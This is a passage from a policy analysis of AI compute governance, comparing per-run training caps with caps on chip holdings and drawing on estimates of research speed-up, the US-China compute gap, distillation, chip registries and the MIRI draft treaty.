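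This use has grown fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in its research department, counted in tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar recent rate for the dollar value of use. Doubling every month would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, so growth will have to slow before long.

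The agents still seem to use only a small part of what OpenAI's chips could support. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Even if OpenAI employed all 10,000 people in Epoch AI's count for the whole industry, its agents would run for about 31,000 workdays each day. The million chips in the table could support about 36 million agent-workdays each day. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's best models may need more compute per token than the model in the table, but the gap is more than a thousandfold.

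The number of copies its chips could run was therefore probably not the main limit on OpenAI's use of research agents in August. The need for human supervision was a more likely one. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports that agents now finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference. As agents need less supervision, a company could use more of its chips to run them, and the size of its holdings would matter more.

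OpenAI's report also describes something close to a natural experiment on how freed chips are used. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure computing environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by new controls will naturally move to other research. This is fairly direct evidence that chips freed by a run cap would not sit idle, although it covers only one week at one company, and the rule restricted a particular model rather than the size of a run.

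### Whether inference can advance the frontier

One might object that inference only uses what a model has already learned. A company with a million chips could then run today's model more often than its rivals, but doing so wouldn't produce a better model, so its spare chips wouldn't affect who advances.

For a single fixed model, the objection is mostly right. In every period of Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off as the number of tokens increases. If a model lacks a necessary ability, a million copies of it will lack that ability too. They may do an enormous amount of work, but that is a different advantage from having the most capable model.

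The objection fails when the results of inference are used to improve the next model. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became far stronger than any human player by learning from games that its own searches had produced. Copies that work as researchers can also find a better training method or fix the software that a training run depends on. The next model can then be more capable with the same 10^25 FLOP. How much this adds depends on how much AI systems speed up research, which companies have only begun to measure.

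Under the EU's counting method, a cap would include all the inference used to generate private training text, but perhaps none of the inference used to run automated AI researchers. A strict cap would therefore give companies a reason to shift inference from generating data to automated research, and the company with the most chips could do the most of that research.

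## Whether total compute decides who advances

A company that does ten times as much research does not usually advance ten times as fast. Its researchers duplicate one another's work, its chips sometimes sit idle for lack of ideas worth testing, and good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The advantage of a large stock of chips therefore depends on how much more compute speeds up research. Analysts have formulas for this and a little evidence, most of it from 2026.

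### From compute to research speed

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a simple formula that other analysts have since borrowed. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, works on AI safety at Redwood, a nonprofit. He suggests that

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and compute is what the researchers have for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed. With the same staff, ten times the compute gives 10^0.45, or about 2.8 times the speed, and a hundred times gives about 7.9.

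The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, not measurements. He also finds compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make an owner with ten times the compute 2 or 5 times as fast. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, so the hundredfold figure is outside that range.

Company budgets offer a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company using its research money efficiently spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for the rest, its exponent would be about 0.67, and ten times the compute would give about 4.6 times the speed.

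Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs. A per-run cap stops progress from larger runs once a company reaches the limit. But he estimates that if AI made a company's staff work four times as fast, its methods would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Under a cap, that company would still advance about 1.4 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15) as it did with neither the cap nor the AI speedup.

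### When AI does the research

The figure of 2.8 assumes that both companies have equally productive staff. That assumption becomes less realistic as AI systems take over the research, because those systems run on chips too. If AI did all the research, a company with ten times the chips could have ten times the labour as well as ten times the experiments. The two exponents add up to 1, so its research would go ten times as fast.

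This is probably too generous to the large owner. Greenblatt argues that hiring ten times as many employees helps much less than making every employee ten times faster. Extra chips mostly let the owner run more copies of its AI researchers, so the middle column below assumes that having ten times as many is worth only as much as making the existing ones about three times faster (the square root of ten).

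| Advantage in compute | Research speed, equal human staff | Research speed, AI staff with duplication | Research speed, AI staff without duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 7.9 times | 28 times | 100 times |

All the figures are illustrative, and companies today are somewhere between the human and AI columns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the transition by treating research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Every task is needed, so as long as people do an important part of the work, extra AI copies spend much of their time waiting for people to finish. Better models shrink the part that only people can do, which makes extra chips more valuable.

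This shift has started. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have started at about 1% or less.

### Substitutes or complements

Greenblatt's formula assumes that companies can exchange labour for compute fairly easily, but they may be able to do so more easily than that, or hardly at all. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when careful thought makes an experiment unnecessary. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other. They usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, an efficient company will use about σ% more compute per employee. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1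 and complements when it is below 1. Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ is exactly 1.

Suppose a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute, and the two inputs start with equal weight. Research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, tenfold if σ is 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it does not rise at all.

If chips and researchers are substitutes, a company with few chips can partly make up for them with better researchers. If they are complements, it can't, and a company with many chips still needs enough researchers to use them. Cheap AI labour would remove the shortage of researchers. Even ten thousand chips could in principle run over 100,000 copies of a model, so if chips and researchers are strong complements, nearly every company would be limited by the chips it has for experiments, and research speed would follow the number of chips quite closely.

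Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in raw operations, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. On that measure σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes labour and compute almost perfect complements. Chips had become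 cheaper, but models had grown so quickly that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

The data can't settle which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train each company's models. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant over time, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

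A run cap would reverse the trend behind the second estimate, because full-size experiments would stop growing and would get cheaper as chips improved.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that experts disagree widely about whether compute will hold back AI-driven research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though AI could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

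### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at a large developer's research. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

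METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

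METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers.

If AI did double the speed of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Larger training runs provide part of the progress, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better methods, and compute hasn't sped up, labour must have risen by the square of the speedup in methods,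 or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the figure to about ten for today, since a company that has been moving faster has also used up the easy ideas faster.

Other estimates of the effect on researchers are lower. Before the METR report, Greenblatt guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

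Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute is unlikely to stay unchanged, as Cotra's condition requires. If researchers can suddenly write and test many more ideas, a sensible company gives them more compute to do it. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research speed through labour alone takes 3.5 times the labour, but doubling both labour and compute is also enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the credit, research compute 36%, and other causes the remaining 20%.

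Tadepalli considers several ways the split could be wrong. Extra compute might get more expensive as Anthropic takes it from customers or bids for scarce chips, but its cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling to bring AI's share back up to 80%. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research, but it would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Finally, labour could count for much more than 55%, though that is hard to reconcile with estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute.

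The available spending figures neither confirm nor refute the argument. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and spending in the first half of 2026 was close to that trend (You). Growth at the old rate would not explain a new acceleration. The sharp rise in the third quarter might explain part of it, or research might have received a growing share of the total, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to tell.

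Whether progress comes more from AI researchers or from research compute matters less for who advances under a run cap, because AI researchers and experiments both run on chips. The part of the gain that doesn't come directly from chips comes from having better models do the research, and a run cap limits how much better the leader's models can be.

### Choosing better experiments

A company can also get more from its chips by running fewer useless experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models do this on eight open-ended research problems. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

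Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching the human standard with 2.3 times less experiment compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For experiments of this kind, 10,000 chips directed by Opus 5.5 would do as much as about 23,000 directed by the experts. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.45 times as fast.

The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, a company whose research model was ten months ahead could make up for a tenfold shortage of experiment compute. But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured progress by the models' final scores instead, they found no acceleration and a doubling time of 14.6 months. The experiments are also tiny. Forty H100-hours provide about 5 × 10^19 FLOP at 35% utilisation, so a run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP is around 200,000 times larger.

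Better judgement narrows the gap between companies only if the smaller one has it and the larger one does not. Anyone can buy access to a model like Opus 5.5, so it improves both companies' experiments by a similar factor and does not change the ratio between their chip holdings. A better model that its developer keeps for internal use widens the gap.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much an older model slows a research team. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot on one well-defined task. If the same factor applied to all research labour, the team with the newer model would be 1.4 times as fast overall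 under Greenblatt's formula, about the same advantage as having twice the compute.

### The American lead over China

The largest real case is the gap between the United States and China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much total AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage could make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast if both companies had equally capable models. This is close to the 1.8 that Greenblatt's formula gives with equal human staff.

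Parrack uses these numbers to argue that the United States has enough compute for "pacing", which means deliberately doing frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. An American company could match its Chinese rival's research with less than a third of its own compute, or use twice as much as the rival and still extend its lead. The rest could go to safety and security. Even if research stayed level, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China across its economy and military.

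Parrack also considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. For example, if China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, a leading American company with a fifth of the US total would have 1.8 units against a pooled Chinese project's 1. Its compute advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold, and by Greenblatt's formula its research would be only 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese project's.

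Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is holding back. A lead in chips would then be worth less, since a rival could buy or make its own. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China has trouble importing and producing advanced chips. After that, the outcome is much harder to predict, because it depends on export rules, smuggling, foreign cloud rentals and Chinese manufacturing.

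The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge the pace and let China get ahead. Parrack's figure of 1.9 for the American advantage applies only when the two sides' models are equally capable. If the Chinese company had a model that made its researchers 1.8 times as productive, as Fable 5 did in METR's pilot, the American advantage would shrink to about 1.4. The American company would still be moving faster and could catch up, unless the Chinese lead in capability kept growing.

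### How followers catch up

These calculations assume that each company has to discover everything for itself. In practice, ideas spread through publications, rumours and researchers who change jobs. Since half of the innovations in Barnett's study took very little compute to find, many should take even less to rediscover.

Epoch AI gives two examples of how quickly others can follow a leader's advance. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies had their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed attempts, which may have used far more compute than the successful one.

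Copying also takes time, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. Even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Leaders also copy followers, and if both sides learn equally from each other, copying does not reduce the advantage of having ten times as many chips.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because a company can only catch up by learning from models stronger than its own. DeepSeek trained existing small models on the output of its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on the science questions. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs severalfold,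 though probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind.

A strict run cap would make distillation more useful, because a follower could train a student model as large as the largest teacher the cap allows. The follower could also benefit from the leader's work on training data, because some of the data's quality passes into the teacher's answers. Epoch AI suggests that such work may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

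A shortage of chips can also lead a company to develop more efficient methods. DeepSeek designed a form of attention called MLA that needs less memory, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO that needs less compute. But it published both, so companies with more chips could use them too.

Talent could offset a lack of chips, but the companies with the most chips also tend to pay best. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. A brilliant small team can beat a large one on a particular problem, but there is little reason to expect smaller companies to have better researchers on average.

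### DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai

DeepSeek is the best evidence that followers can keep up. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while its very speculative figure for o1 is ten times higher. On these figures, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed R1 but not o1. DeepSeek achieved similar results with much less training compute, but only after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked, so R1 does not show that DeepSeek could have got there first.

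MiniMax seems to have relied more on distillation. Anthropic accused it, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1. But final training runs took up less than a quarter of MiniMax's research spending, and they should have taken up most of it if copying had replaced most of the company's research.

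At Z.ai the share was only about an eighth, close to OpenAI's. Even if Z.ai learned from others, it spent most of its research compute on other work. Its chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies have not fallen far behind in capability, and Parrack puts the American lead in research at only a few months. A large advantage in compute has evidently not produced an equally large lead. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai have not overtaken the leaders, and because they are among the most successful followers, they probably make catching up look easier than it is for most companies.

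### When holdings decide the lead

If ideas keep getting harder to find and both companies keep growing, the faster researcher doesn't get further ahead every year. Suppose each company's research effort triples every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use in their rough calibration, and the leader always puts in 2.8 times as much as the follower. In about 11 months, the follower will put in as much effort as the leader does today. In the long run, it follows the same path about 11 months later, even if it copies nothing.

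The general formula is

lead in years = ln(ratio of research effort) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effort),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This table applies it to the research speeds calculated earlier.

| Advantage in compute | Lead with equal human staff | Lead with AI staff and no duplication |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 25 months |
| 100 times | 23 months | 50 months |

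These are illustrations, but a six-month lead from a 3.5-fold compute advantage roughly matches the lead Parrack describes. So the short American lead is not by itself strong evidence of imitation. MiniMax and Z.ai are a better test. If each had about a twentieth of Anthropic's compute, the formula would put them around 15 months behind. A lag of only a few months would mean that copying had made up for much of the difference in compute.

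If a follower can reproduce each of the leader's advances within six months, extra chips can't keep the leader more than six months ahead for long. But they can make that lead more valuable by allowing more progress in the same time. At the doubled pace that METR reports, six months bring as much progress as a year did before.

The ceiling depends on access, because a follower can distill a model that customers can use but not one that its developer keeps to itself. Companies already have stronger models internally than they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Under a run cap, companies' best models would differ mainly in the methods used to make them, so companies would have more reason to hide those methods. But secrecy requires good security, and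 Parrack warns that a state that steals a model's parameters could erase most of a lead overnight.

A company's own AI could also make its lead grow, because better models speed up research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would keep accelerating without more compute or staff only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. In September they estimated the figure at around 9% and rising. The follower stays a fairly steady distance behind while the figure is below the threshold, but above it the leader speeds up more than the follower, and the capability gap keeps widening unless the follower can copy quickly.

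Large chip holdings would therefore decide who leads if AI did most of the research and the leader could keep its models and methods secret. They would matter even more if useful tests had to be close to full size. As long as people still do essential parts of the work and rivals can learn from released models, a tenfold advantage in chips probably gives a lead of several months to a year.

All these estimates assume that the follower's supply of chips and researchers keeps growing quickly. If its research effort grew only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and the leader's growth slowed equally, the same tenfold advantage in chips would be worth about two and a half years instead of 11 months.

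## Caps on total chip holdings

A per-run cap leaves the owner of a million chips with most of its research advantage, so an obvious alternative is to limit the chips themselves. A holdings cap limits the total chip capacity that an organisation or country may own or use, whatever the purpose. The closest precedents limit how many chips a country may import or where people may keep them, so they give only partial guidance on how a cap on companies would work.

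### Whose chips count

A cap on each organisation's chips addresses the gap between companies most directly, but the regulator has to decide which company each chip counts towards. If chips count towards their owner, the cap would barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, while Google would have to give up chips that its cloud customers depend on. Counting chips towards the company that uses them is a better measure of research capacity, but the regulator then needs rental records as well as an inventory, and has to decide whether to limit peak or average use. A company that rents a million chips for six months and none for the next six has a peak of a million and an average of 500,000 over the year.

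A per-country cap usually counts chips by location, because customs officers can check which chips cross a border but not who uses them from abroad. It doesn't limit differences between companies within the country, since a government could let one company have the whole allowance.

The remaining form of cap is a small limit, perhaps a few dozen chips, above which chips must be kept in monitored facilities. The limit applies to chips that are physically together or connected, regardless of who owns or rents them. It restricts only unmonitored holdings and sets no maximum on the total.

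| Form of limit | Cloud provider | Company that rents everything | Parent firm with three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per organisation, by ownership | All its chips count, including those its customers use | Escapes the cap | One allowance, if the law treats the group as one owner |
| Per organisation, by use | Only chips doing its own work count | All its rented chips count | One allowance or three, depending on how the law treats affiliates |
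| Per country, by location | Uses up the host country's allowance | Can rent in another country | Can put its labs in different countries |
| Monitored facilities | Must declare its sites | Works inside its provider's declared sites | Must declare its sites, but can have any number of chips |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly had a country-level limit. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, and BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes it as covering advanced chips and the parameters of certain closed AI models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the rule divided the world into three groups. It put no allocation on a favoured group of countries, and BIS would normally refuse exports to a prohibited group. Each remaining country, large or small, had a default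 allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the allocation comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

A country that made satisfactory security commitments to the US government could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The allocations covered exports from 2025 through 2027, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk, and only shipments after the rule's effective date counted. The rule therefore limited how many chips a country could add over three years, regardless of how many it already had.

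Fifty thousand H100s are about 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 35% utilisation, they could complete around 55 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year. A country at its limit could have trained models as large as a strict per-run cap allows, but it would have had far less compute for experiments than the biggest American companies.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but the Trump administration dropped it that month, so nobody knows how well the allocations would have worked. US policy is still unsettled. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between making deals with China and enforcing controls on chips and compute more strictly.

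A limit on a country's chip holdings can also be set as a ratio to another country's. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the United States could export enough chips to keep its compute advantage fixed instead of maximizing it. A fixed ratio would let both countries' holdings grow while preserving the leader's advantage. The article argues that the number of chips matters as much as their quality, and notes that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200s.

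Caps on total chip holdings are hard to put into a treaty. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Equal caps would avoid that problem, but the United States would have to give up its lead in total compute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts at roughly tenfold.

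### Registries and hidden chips

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* defines a hardware cap as a limit on the chips that an actor may "own and use". It gives the example of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, about five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. To enforce such a cap, a central registry would record who has each chip, and a mechanism on the chip would help verify its location. The paper also considers limiting the operations an actor performs in a given period, for instance to 10^21 FLOP a month, roughly what one H100 can do in that time. This limit is similar to a hardware cap, except that it would let someone own idle chips.

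Chips could also enforce an allowance themselves by counting their own operations and stopping at an authorised limit, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes. The paper estimates that software updates for existing chips could be ready within a year, while secure hardware would take several years.

Proposals for international agreements often include chip registries but rarely cap a company's total holdings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations and two limit chip production, but none of the policies it lists caps one company's total holdings. Two of the proposals set hard limits on computing speed, equal to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The higher limit is Aguirre's and applies to each running AI system.

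New chips are fairly easy to register. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre. Existing chips are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

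Whether hidden chips matter depends on the size of the cap. Satellites can reliably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, because a site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Inspectors can't fully rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone is deliberately hiding it.

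A high cap on large companies is easier to verify than a low cap on everyone, at least for owned chips. A company allowed 500,000 chips would gain only 2% from a secret site of 10,000. It would need ten such sites to gain 20%, and each one would increase the risk of a leak. A limit of a few dozen chips is much harder to police because one container could hold several times that many. To count rented chips, inspectors would also have to match each cloud provider's customers to its machines.

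### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines per-run training caps with chip monitoring and limits on research. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval.

Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, would have to be kept in a facility that the country has declared. Chips count as a group if they are in one place, work on a task together, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. One rack-sized Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server exceeds the limit. Countries would have 120 days to find and consolidate these chips and submit a register of their types, locations and serial numbers. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give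 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the run thresholds. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do small runs, but an illegal run would take too long to be practical.

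A company could still privately own a million chips in declared facilities under this treaty. An executive council could limit worldwide chip production, but the treaty sets no maximum for individual companies. It instead restricts how chips are used. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so the company could not use its spare chips to test a new training method at 10^23 FLOP. Research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI is restricted at any size, as is research into more efficient AI chips. In principle, these restrictions would remove much of the research value of a large stock of chips.

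Scher and colleagues consider the research limits necessary because better methods would otherwise undermine the other limits. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

Running existing models would stay legal. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is less reliable now that OpenAI and Anthropic use large numbers of AI agents in their research. Inspectors would have to distinguish chips running research agents from chips serving customers, which is much harder than distinguishing training from inference.

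### Rules for companies

A cap per organisation needs a legal definition of the organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) provide a useful template in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want AI law to cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their illustrative test would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year, or fewer if some of the money goes to salaries.

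A company that passed that level would take on duties, which could range from disclosing risks to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants, but the test would not limit how many chips it could hold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the test would need revising less often than a training threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. A spending test also counts rented chips automatically. The same idea appears in discussions of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legally binding rules. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one, and describes a design in which all frontier developers would have to follow its rules.

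### Five companies with 500,000 chips each

Suppose a law limits each of the five large American developers to 500,000 H100-equivalents, counted by use. The holdings in this table are Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, and the other figures are illustrations based on them. Each run is at the cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the calculations assume 35% utilisation with every chip used for training.

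| Developer | H100-equivalents before the cap | Full-size runs a year before the cap | Reduction in total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | about 1,900 | 71% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | about 1,700 | 68% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | about 1,300 | 58% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | about 1,100 | 50% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | about 680 | 19% |

Under the cap, each company could do about 550 full-size runs a year. OpenAI would lose its 2.8-to-1 advantage over SpaceXAI, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast with equal staff. OpenAI would still have 50 times as many chips as a small company with 10,000, down from 174 times as many.

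The cap would also slow research at the largest companies, though by a smaller proportion than it cuts their chips. According to the formula, if each company kept the same staff and the same share of chips for research, OpenAI's research would run at about 57% of its former speed and SpaceXAI's at about 91%.

A holdings cap also limits run size, but only loosely. Without a separate run cap, a company could use all 500,000 chips for 100 days to train a model with about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 150 times what a run cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow.

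The five companies would give up a total of about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, enough to bring seven more companies up to the limit. Most of these chips belong to cloud companies, which would look for other customers to rent them. Total research might therefore fall much less than the five companies' research, and it would be spread among more competitors. Slowing the whole field would also require a limit on chip production or on each country's total chip holdings.

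### Lost services

The cap would quickly affect customers. If OpenAI divided its chips evenly between research and customers, as its 2025 spending suggests, it had about 870,000 chips for each. The same split under the cap would leave 250,000 for customers. Even if OpenAI stopped all research and used all 500,000 chips for customers, it could not serve everyone it served before.

One reply is that other companies could serve those customers with the chips OpenAI gave up. They could also run OpenAI's models under licence, as Microsoft already does on its own machines. But if licensed chips don't count towards OpenAI's limit, it could hand all its customers over to partners and use its full 500,000 chips for research. Its research compute would then fall by about 43% instead of 71%. Counting the licensed chips would prevent this, but customers would then lose services.

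### Setting the level

A cap above every company's current holdings has no immediate effect, but a fast-growing company would soon reach it. If OpenAI's capacity kept quadrupling every year, it would have grown from 1.74 million chips to a cap of 2 million in about five weeks, and to a cap of 10 million in 15 months. A high cap could therefore stop the gap from growing without taking chips away from anyone, which is probably easier politically.

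A low cap would affect hospitals, universities and companies with no interest in building general-purpose AI. It might also fail at its main purpose, because half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. The MIRI draft avoids some collateral damage by allowing exemptions for training runs in areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and inspectors can examine those runs one by one. Exempting a stock of chips is riskier, because its owner could switch the same chips from drug discovery to language models within a day.

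A ban on new data centres would be a cruder version of a holdings cap. IFP, an American think tank, warns that a political backlash against AI could lead to broad bans of this kind, and considers them poorly reasoned. If such a ban stopped all growth in chip holdings, it would preserve the ratios between companies' holdings, and whoever had the most chips when it began would keep that advantage.

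### Affiliates, foreign sites and joint projects

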